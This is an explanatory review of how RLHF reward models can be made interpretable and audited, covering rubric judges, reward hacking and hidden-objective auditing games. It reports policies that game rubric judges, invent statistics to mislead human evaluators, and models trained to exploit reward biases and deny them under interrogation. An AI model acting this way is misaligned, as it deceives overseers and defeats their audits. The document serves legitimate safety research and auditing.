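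GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Yet the feature's score was 0.59, and a positive score means it was more active in the preferred answers, which were supposed to be safer. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of such content, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with a request. Someone who read only the description would expect the reward model to penalise the feature.

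Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly each one favoured safe behaviour. They then changed the data and trained new reward models, rather than editing the network. Reversing the labels of the top 0.5%, or about 500 comparisons, lowered the smaller model's score on RewardBench's safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing the top 5% lowered it to 71.8%, while the model's score on chat questions rose slightly, from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8%.

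So the features pick out comparisons that matter for safety, whether or not their names are accurate. They would also help someone sabotage a dataset without making the reward model worse at ordinary chat. The benefits for an honest developer were smaller. Dropping the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons raised the safety score to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Dropping a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%.

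### Building the features into the score

In SAFER, the autoencoder sits beside the reward model, so a feature's link to the score is indirect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one inside. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama model's layers, passes the result through a sparse autoencoder and computes the score directly from the features:

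score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The later layers have been removed, so nothing can compensate for a missing feature as C did for A. Changing a feature's weight changes the score by a known amount, and only for answers in which that feature is active. In the version made by truncating an 8-billion-parameter model, up to 192 of about 65,000 features can be active for one answer.

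GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them. Features with positive weights included "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", while those with negative weights included "harmful actions and advice" and "derogatory and offensive". Some of the example passages fit these names poorly. One passage for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer any other questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. A developer who increased the weight on "ethical considerations" might therefore also increase the reward for a polite closing line. A search found a similar bonus for "Hope this helps!" in another reward model.

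Zhang and colleagues tested editing a reward model by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety. Scores for safe answers to safety questions clearly rose, while scores for all other answers in the benchmark barely changed overall. But this second group combined unsafe answers to safety questions with answers on all other subjects, so a change in the unsafe answers' scores could be hard to see. They also measured only the scores and did not train a policy on the edited reward model.

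### Named dimensions

A developer can also name a reward model's dimensions in advance. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which learns from ratings on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity. A small second network, called the gate, sets the weight of each dimension based on the prompt.

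Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. An answer gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for honesty, and the gate gives these weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the overall score is 0.32 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.67. A reader can see that safety had more weight than honesty, and could check whether the gate shifts towards helpfulness when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. But the scores and weights don't show how the network arrived at 0.5 for honesty, or why the gate gave honesty so little weight.

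A dimension named "honesty" also measures honesty only as well as the ratings it was trained on. Most of ArmoRM's dimensions were highly correlated with verbosity, so an answer could score higher on several supposedly separate dimensions just by being longer. Wang's team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each dimension, choosing the multiples so that no rank correlation with verbosity remained on the UltraFeedback dataset. This removes the correlation on average across that dataset's answers, but it could return once training moves the policy towards different answers.

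Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for not testing whether each dimension measures what its name suggests. Their own model rates every answer on ten concepts, such as coherence and truthfulness, and computes a score only from those ratings. They train it on GPT-4o's labels of which of two answers is better on each concept, and report how accurately it predicts those labels. Since labelling every pair on ten concepts is expensive, the training procedure picks the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. This improved the concept predictions faster than choosing labels at random, with about the same accuracy on overall preferences.

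However, Laguna and colleagues calculated those overall preferences as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels instead of collecting them from people, which guaranteed that ten concepts would be enough to explain them. Real annotators may care about something that isn't on the list, such as humour. A model trained on their choices would then predict those choices better if it encoded some information about humour in its "readability" score. Researchers call this leakage, and Laguna's team warns that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to it.

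### Written rationales

A generative reward model writes a rationale for its verdict, which looks more like a person's explanation than a list of features does. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports that selecting good reasoning for training makes such a model outperform both scalar reward models and other generative ones. It selects reasoning by the likelihood another language model assigns to it, which tests whether the text is plausible but not whether the reasoning determined the verdict.

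*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares these rationales with human ones. It breaks people's reasons for preferring an answer into separate points and has a language model count how many appear in the reward model's rationale. Models with similar accuracy differed widely on this measure. Training only on verdicts made the rationales less like people's, but training on the reasons as well raised the share of people's points that the rationales included from 25% to 37%.

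That finding fits the work of Lai and colleagues, who found many correct verdicts with unsound rationales and saw one policy collapse after training on them. But both tests measure whether a rationale is good, and a model could choose the longer answer first and then recite all the human reasons. To test whether the reasons affect the verdict, a developer would have to change them and see whether the verdict changes too. For example, the developer could replace "the answer warns about kidney damage" with "the answer omits the risk of kidney damage" and let the model continue from there. If the model still picks the same winner, that sentence probably didn't decide the verdict.

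### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Using an LLM judge with a rubric also makes the reward criteria readable, but the developer writes them beforehand, whereas ARGO extracts them from a finished reward model. In the common form, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If a warning about blood pressure is worth 5 points, a warning about kidneys 3 and advice to ask a pharmacist 2, an answer with only the two warnings scores 0.8.

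Rubric scores still come from a neural network. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus the judge's biases plus noise, so a policy can raise its reward by exploiting the biases. To measure this effect, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

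At regular intervals, Mahmoud's team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions. They gave full marks when an answer met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted statements that were only roughly on topic.

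The weak judge's scores kept rising to the end of training, so they didn't reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, at about the time the outside judges' scores peaked.

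Problems remained even with a stronger judge. Mahmoud's team asked the three outside judges to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

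This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting, and the outside judges are language models with their own biases. But such judges tend to favour wordy answers, which would have worked against this result.

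Readability would have helped here, because someone who added up the weights before training could have predicted the padding, as with the three-feature formula that rewarded citations. They could then have added penalties for false claims, although listing every way an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing what it should include.

Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't rely on a reward from any particular criterion. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a language model imitate a policy that exploits the rubric, then repairs the defects this exposes before training starts. Both methods address gaps in the criteria more directly than a judge's misreading of the criteria.

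### Whether readability costs accuracy

ArmoRM, SARM and an LLM judge have each beaten an ordinary reward model on a benchmark. The figures below come from Wang's and Zhang's teams. The LLM judges were general-purpose models without custom rubrics.

| Benchmark | More readable method | Score | Ordinary reward model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | ArmoRM | 89.0 | The Llama 3 reward model inside ArmoRM | 83.6 |
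| RewardBench 2 | ArmoRM | 66.5 | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | SARM, 4.3 billion weights | 73.6 | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | SARM, 2.7 billion weights | 64.2 | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 |

ArmoRM's gain on the original benchmark provides the most direct comparison, because Wang's team kept the underlying network frozen while adding the dimensions and the gate. But they trained those additions on further ratings and comparisons, so the extra data may explain some of the gain. When Zhang's team replaced SARM's trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised one, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. This shows that the pretrained features helped SARM, but it doesn't show how SARM compares with an ordinary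 reward model that has the same base and data.

These results show that reward models at this level of performance can be readable without performing much worse. We don't yet know whether the same is true of the best models. The best reward model on RewardBench 2 that Malik and colleagues list is an ordinary scalar model that scores 84.1%. That is more than ten points above SARM, but the two models were trained on different data.

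## Whether the reward model's opacity compounds the policy's

A developer might choose a readable reward model in the hope of understanding the policy better. This assumes that an opaque reward model makes the policy more opaque than it would otherwise be. Several research teams have claimed that it does. Murthy and colleagues write that an opaque learned reward makes the resulting model harder to interpret. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear which features earn a high score from a reward model, and that training distils these unclear signals into the policy's weights, which makes the policy's objectives hard to audit.

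The argument has four steps:

1. We can't say fully what the reward model rewards.
2. We can't say fully how the policy produces its answers.
3. The policy's dispositions, meaning the kinds of answer it tends to give, depend on the reward model.
4. So explaining why the policy has these dispositions requires explaining both networks.

"Compound" can mean that an explanation of the policy has two gaps instead of one. It can also mean that training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or that the policy learns to look good to the people who later check it. The four steps support only the first claim. The other two need evidence about what training does.

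### Two gaps in one explanation

Nobody can fully explain the reward model or the policy, but an auditor rarely needs a full explanation. For example, an auditor who wants to know why a chatbot writes so many lists doesn't need to know how the reward model scores poetry.

How much a disposition depends on the reward model varies. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy gives

log odds after training = log odds in the reference policy + difference in score / beta.

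For the "Let's dive in" tic, the reference policy contributes −2.2, while the half-point bonus contributes 1 at a beta of 0.5 and 5 at a beta of 0.1. The reward model therefore explains more of the tic when the KL penalty is weak. Other dispositions, such as writing grammatical English, come almost entirely from the reference policy.

The conclusion also conflates how the policy works now with how it came to work that way. A developer could delete the reward model after training without changing the policy's answers. A complete account of how the policy produces an answer can therefore leave out the reward model, but an account of how the policy acquired a habit has to include it.

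Explaining why the tic spread requires less knowledge of the reward model than the argument assumes. It is enough to know that the reward model added half a point for the tic, which counterfactual pairs can measure without access to the model's internals. Why it added half a point is a separate question, and the answer may lie in its weights, base model or training comparisons. Leaving that question open doesn't by itself make the policy opaque, because every cause has causes of its own.

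However, uncertainty about the scores can lead to greater uncertainty about the policy. Suppose tests show only that the bonus for the tic is between −0.2 and 0.2 points, and the reference policy uses the tic in 10% of answers. With a beta of 1, the best policy will use it in 8% to 12% of answers. With a beta of 0.1, the range is 1.5% to 45%. This is a form of compounding, but it matters mainly before training, when the policy has to be predicted from its reward model. Once the policy exists, anyone with access to it can sample a thousand answers and count how many contain the tic.

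The policy inherits the reward model's ethical opacity, but the opacity doesn't compound. If outsiders don't know whose judgments trained the reward model, they don't know whose judgments shaped the policy either. The same fact is missing in both cases, so disclosing whose judgments were used would supply it for both networks.

### Errors that training magnifies

Beigi and colleagues also say that opacity amplifies reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores through cues that have little to do with quality. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, say that an opaque reward can enable it. Taken literally, these claims can't be right, because the training algorithm uses only the score. A half-point error in the score has the same effect on the policy whether or not anyone can read the reward model's weights.

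Policies also exploit errors in readable rewards. The three-feature formula would lead a policy to pad its answers with citations, and the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on written rubrics made more false claims. An opaque reward model that scored every answer correctly would cause neither problem. Opacity makes errors harder to find before training starts. This is a good reason to inspect a reward model, but it is a weaker claim than the one Beigi's team makes.

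New comparisons may not expose such errors once nearly every answer has the same tic. Casper and colleagues point out that features the reward model underrates also disappear from these comparisons.

Features that the reward model underrates are harder to notice than those it overrates. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers admit uncertainty, and the reward model wrongly takes half a point off for this. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy admits uncertainty in about 0.07% of answers. Before training, 18% of random pairs of answers would have contained exactly one that admitted uncertainty. Afterwards, only 0.15% would, so annotators would almost never get the chance to choose such an answer. An auditor reading a few hundred of the policy's answers might notice that it mentioned goblins too often, but probably wouldn't notice that it had stopped admitting uncertainty. In this case,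 not knowing what the reward model penalises does make the policy harder to understand.

### Learning to satisfy the evaluators

The usual way to check a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people whether its answers are good. Casper and colleagues note that this check and the training both rely on human approval, so they will tend to fail together.

The earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers shows how this can distort the evidence. The winning answer scored 2.5 points above average, and half of that was the reward model's error. Suppose people then judge the winner with errors as large as the reward model's. If the errors are unrelated, people will on average see the real gain of 1.25 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, they will on average see a gain of 2.25 points. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it is likely to share some of their errors.

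Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One set of policies answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. Another policy wrote programs.

For the questions, Wen's team used two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that their evaluators mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

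They then hired 35 people to judge answers, allowing three minutes for each answer, and ten computer science and electronic engineering students to judge programs, allowing ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the work came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
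|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only the problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen's team rewarded true correctness instead, the policy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the rewards were responsible.

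After RLHF, the policy argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more persuasive evidence. In one case, it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

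Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the policy's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers. Other researchers had used a similar probe to detect flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

The study has serious problems, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models were never given the passages. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true to the text. The policy was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question, so the policy usually had no way to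 learn the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the Chatbot Arena reward model by using a newer Llama model that could take in the whole passage and having it reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't improve much, but changing the model or the prompts was enough to stop accuracy from falling. In their summary, they blame the missing text alone, which their results don't support.

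They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the experiments with the other reward model or the programs. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluation also has such limits, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can come to accept more wrong answers when the reward doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but poor evidence of how often this happens when developers give both networks the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators.

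Giving evaluators more time may not fix the problem. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Unreadable weights didn't cause the policy to mislead evaluators in either of Wen's tasks. Chandna's team discovered the missing passages by reading a few lines of code, and the programming reward was a rule anyone could understand. A misleading policy exploits a blind spot that the reward shares with the evaluators. An opaque reward model makes such a blind spot harder to detect, but a readable one can have it too.

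### Reading the reward back from the policy

One objection to the whole argument is that an auditor can infer what the reward model rewarded from the policy itself. In the tic example, the implicit reward computed from the policies before and after training is 0.5 points higher for answers with the tic, which matches the original bonus. If an auditor can do this for any feature, little of what the reward model rewards stays hidden.

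The calculation requires knowing the reference policy and beta, and it assumes that training came close to the optimum. If beta was 0.1 and training stopped when the tic had reached 40% of answers instead of 94%, the calculation returns a bonus of 0.18. An auditor who doesn't know beta can't distinguish a bonus of 0.5 at a beta of 0.5 from a bonus of 0.1 at a beta of 0.1, because both produce the same policy.

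Beigi and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, with only samples from the trained and reference policies. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference policy, then trained a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer. They used the same multi-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula as Ziegler and colleagues. The best-fitting scores equal the implicit reward divided by beta, plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so the method recovers the reward without its scale.

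To test the method, Beigi's team trained Llama 2 policies on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and they ranked 84–88% of answer pairs the same way. The team then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' 46–49% of the time, close to an even split. But each original policy came from a single, known training stage. With a commercial model, the reconstructed reward would combine the effects of every training stage since the reference policy.

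The reconstructed reward is also a neural network, so on its own it replaces one opaque network with another. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split its score into features, then looked for features that contributed unusually large amounts to the scores of answers already known to exploit the reward. They found 22 features for a length bias and grouped them into wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and padding. This step requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the problem, so it is poorly suited to finding a bias that nobody has noticed.

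Penalising the suspect features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the policy refused harmful requests about as often as before. A reconstruction that doesn't exactly match the original reward can therefore still help a developer repair a policy.

Joselowitz and colleagues trained small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million weights, to avoid toxic text, then recovered rewards from them. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84% of texts correctly. However, the method learned from pairs of non-toxic answers from the trained policy and toxic answers from the original model, so the researchers had already supplied the difference it needed to find. Both recovered rewards also matched the toxicity labels better than the reward used in training did, so accuracy on the labels doesn't show how faithfully the method recovered the original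 reward.

Both teams acknowledge that many different rewards can explain the same policy. Reading back a reward also measures how the policy changed, whatever caused the change. In the earlier illustration of the goblin case, creature words tripled from 0.05% to 0.15% of ordinary answers, which had never received the Nerdy reward. At a beta of 0.5, the calculation would return a bonus of about 0.55 points for creature words in those answers, although the actual bonus was zero. That figure shows what the policy favours, but it would mislead someone looking for the faulty reward. So the objection is partly right. An auditor can learn a good deal about what training favoured without seeing the reward model, but can't tell from the policy which part of the training was responsible.

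### Whether a separate reward model makes things worse

A separate reward model may make the training easier to understand because it gives developers something extra to inspect. They can test it before the policy exists and use it to score answers that the policy would never write. It may also be easier to summarise than the raw choices it learned from, as Sodhi and colleagues suspect.

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but the policy is the same kind of network, with just as many unreadable weights, and it can still learn to favor lists from the comparisons. This suggests that a reward model's opacity doesn't make policies much more opaque. DPO's implicit reward is no easier to read, because it comes from the policy's own probabilities. Explaining a DPO policy's lists by its high implicit reward for lists therefore only restates that the policy tends to write them.

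This is a strong objection to blaming the second network. The best reply is that DPO removes the reward model but still leaves us to explain how many individual choices became a general preference for lists. In RLHF, part of that generalisation happens in a reward model that a developer can test separately, whereas in DPO all of it happens inside the policy. Two partial explanations may be easier to find than one complete one, in which case a second opaque network could help.

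Beigi and colleagues compared the methods differently, by training one model with DPO to imitate an existing RLHF policy and another on their reconstructed reward. The DPO model copied the policy slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against the original, while the other model's was 48.1%. They argue that DPO can't support their feature analysis because it produces no separate reward network. But their reconstruction works from samples, so an auditor could apply it to a DPO policy too.

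None of these results measures how well people understand policies trained with and without a reward model. To test this directly, researchers could train two policies on the same comparisons, one with DPO and one with a reward model, and give auditors everything each method produced. The auditors would then predict how each policy answers new prompts. If their predictions were more accurate for the policy trained with a reward model, the reward model would have made that policy easier to understand, despite being opaque itself.

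### Judging the policy by its behaviour

Another objection is that only the policy's behaviour matters, because users only ever deal with its answers. Similarly, doctors prescribe some medicines based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Wen's study supports this view in one respect, because the researchers had an answer key and could see that evaluators were accepting more wrong answers without interpreting either network.

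But a behavioural test covers only what someone thought to test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Knowing that the reward included users' thumbs-up ratings was a reason to add one. So information about the reward can improve behavioural testing even if it doesn't explain how the policy works.

Many tasks also have no answer key. A person judging the tone of a condolence letter may like the same empty phrases that the annotators liked. Casper and colleagues recommend combining safeguards that fail in different ways, though they warn that such safeguards may be hard to find. For example, bereaved people could judge the letters some days after reading them, when a pleasant first impression has faded. Their judgments would be slower and more expensive to collect, but would probably share fewer errors with the choices annotators made in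 a minute or two.

### Whether a readable reward gives a readable policy

Someone can know exactly what counts as winning in chess without knowing why a strong chess network prefers one move to another. Likewise, a developer who could read every detail of a reward would know what training favoured, but not how the policy had learned to produce it.

In Wen's programming task, for example, the reward was a readable rule, yet the policy's wrong programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the policy could write at most 384 tokens, which would encourage compact code. If so, the token limit, which was also a readable rule, had an effect that nobody intended.

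Even a correct reward can leave the policy's goal uncertain. Casper and colleagues explain that a policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently if the right goal always coincides with something else during training. Suppose a policy earns a point for every correct verdict on a student's arithmetic, and all the students in the training prompts happen to be right. A policy that checks the sums and a policy that agrees with everyone will earn the same points. A prompt containing a wrong sum will reveal which policy training has produced, but reading the reward rule won't. The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy personality shows that a real policy can also carry a habit well outside the prompts where that habit was rewarded.

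A readable reward for a general chatbot is likely to leave out many situations. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson used the phrase "the curse of flexibility" for software so versatile and complex that nobody knows everything it should and shouldn't do, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues apply the idea to language models. In situations the reward leaves out, the policy's behaviour depends on its reference policy and on how it generalises from other rewards.

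A readable reward model would help people predict some of a policy's habits and explain where they came from, but it wouldn't make the policy's workings readable. Compounding is most worrying when the policy learns to satisfy its evaluators. People can manage without a full explanation of a network as long as they can judge its answers reliably, and training against a reward that shares their blind spots makes their judgment less reliable. The reward model's opacity makes this worse by hiding the shared blind spots, but making the model readable wouldn't remove them.

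## What auditors of a trained model need to see

In an audit, someone independent of a model's developer checks a stated claim about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about companies that check their own work. Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

An independent auditor of a language model trained with RLHF might need to see only the policy, or might also need the reward model and records of how the developer used it.

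### Matching the evidence to the claim

An auditor can usually check a claim about a policy's behaviour by querying it. If a developer says its chatbot gives men and women the same advice, the auditor can send thousands of questions that differ only in the asker's sex and compare the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a simple audit of this kind. They trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently to varying degrees, then trained other networks to estimate how large the difference was for each classifier. More queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did.

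Auditors need many more queries to find rare behaviour. If a policy does something in one answer out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of the behaviour appearing at least once, and may still fail to notice it.

Claims about why a policy behaves as it does are harder to check than claims about what it does. Anyone could have counted how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. But when OpenAI traced the mentions to the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, outsiders had to trust the company's explanation, because they had neither the reward signal nor the answers it had scored.

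The table below lists some claims and the evidence required for each. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training, and a reward log records a policy's answers during training and the reward each received.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The policy gives men and women the same advice | The policy and many queries |
| Annotators preferred accurate answers to confident ones | The preference data, the annotators' instructions and a way to check accuracy |
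| The reward model gives no bonus for flattery | The reward model's scores for answers the auditor chooses |
| A habit spread during reinforcement learning, not earlier | Checkpoints from before and after that stage |
| The reward for a playful style caused the habit | The reward model, the reward logs and ideally a second training run without that reward |
| The policy has no hidden objective | No fixed list, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for |

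If a policy opens 23% of its answers with "Let's dive in" and a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning opens 10% that way, the auditor knows that reinforcement learning made the phrase more common. To learn whether the reward model favoured the phrase itself, the auditor also needs the reward model's scores for answers with and without it.

The reward model may not be enough if the developer combined several signals. In the earlier illustration based on GPT-4o, the weight given to user ratings determined whether flattery gained or lost points, so an auditor who had both signals but not their weights couldn't tell whether training had encouraged or discouraged it. The auditor could find out from the reward logs, which contain the combined reward for each answer. But the logs cover only answers that the policy wrote, so the auditor still needs the reward model to test others.

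Auditors also need evidence that they have received the right reward model, or all of them if training used several. Bai and colleagues retrained theirs roughly every week, so a single version would cover only a small part of the training. Auditors can partly check that they have the right model by rescoring a sample of logged answers. If an answer's score is 1.2 in the log but 1.7 when rescored, the developer either used a different model or adjusted the score.

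Rescoring can't reveal a training run that the developer left out of the logs. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. They list the company's records of how it used its computing power as one source of evidence. If those records showed several thousand chips running for a week without explanation, an auditor would have reason to ask for more logs. They also list checkpoint histories, training procedures and staff interviews as useful access, though they have no separate entry for reward models.

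Casper and colleagues were more specific about RLHF. They wanted developers to tell the public or auditors how they selected and trained annotators, how they chose the examples for feedback, which loss function they used, how they modelled disagreement among annotators and what their tests of the reward model found. A developer could report all of this without sharing any weights. An auditor with only the report could learn, for instance, that the developer treated disagreement as noise, but would have to rely on the developer's tests for any claim about bias.

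### A model trained to exploit its reward

The hardest claim in the table to test is that a policy has no hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied how auditors might test it. They built a model that exploited biases in reward models and concealed this, then asked four teams to investigate it.

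The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it act on these biases and hide its objective. The model learned both what a reward model would favour and that it should seek the reward.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it queries did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Giving a team both weights and data also makes it hard to tell which mattered more.

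Querying the model did reveal some information. The model disclosed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a third-person description of an assistant's behaviour. Marks's team also used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the synthetic documents to look for the objective inside the network.

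Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Their documents describe 52 biases. They used 46 to train the model's behaviour and held out five as a test. In the last stage of training they used a supposed penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behaviour, which is apparently the remaining bias.

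For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, four of them under instructions to maximise the reward model's score. An LLM judge then counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. A salad dressing recipe that included chocolate and gave quantities to needless decimal places would score two points. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Afterwards, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although it had encountered them only in the documents.

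A final round of DPO trained the model to deny its biases. In 100 automated interrogations of three turns each, confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator already knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply. The two indirect methods that had sometimes worked on the original model also failed.

The replication's reward came from a judge that checked answers against a written list of biases, not from a reward network trained on human preferences. An auditor who had the list could have predicted many of the policy's odd habits before training. With only the policy, they would have to guess why it put chocolate in a Caesar dressing.

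Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for the objective with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among its 20 most active features, they found one that responded when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also to the documents about reward model biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have led an auditing team to that objective.

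### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used language models to compare auditing tools, because a model can start each attempt afresh, whereas a person who has played an auditing game once already knows the answer. An agent that could chat with Marks's model, inspect its internals and search its training data found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early hypothesis and ignored others. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

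Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. But the company had also used it while developing the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri's team planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

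With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% when another language model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the network's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best methods based on prompts and replies. Steering the model's activations toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

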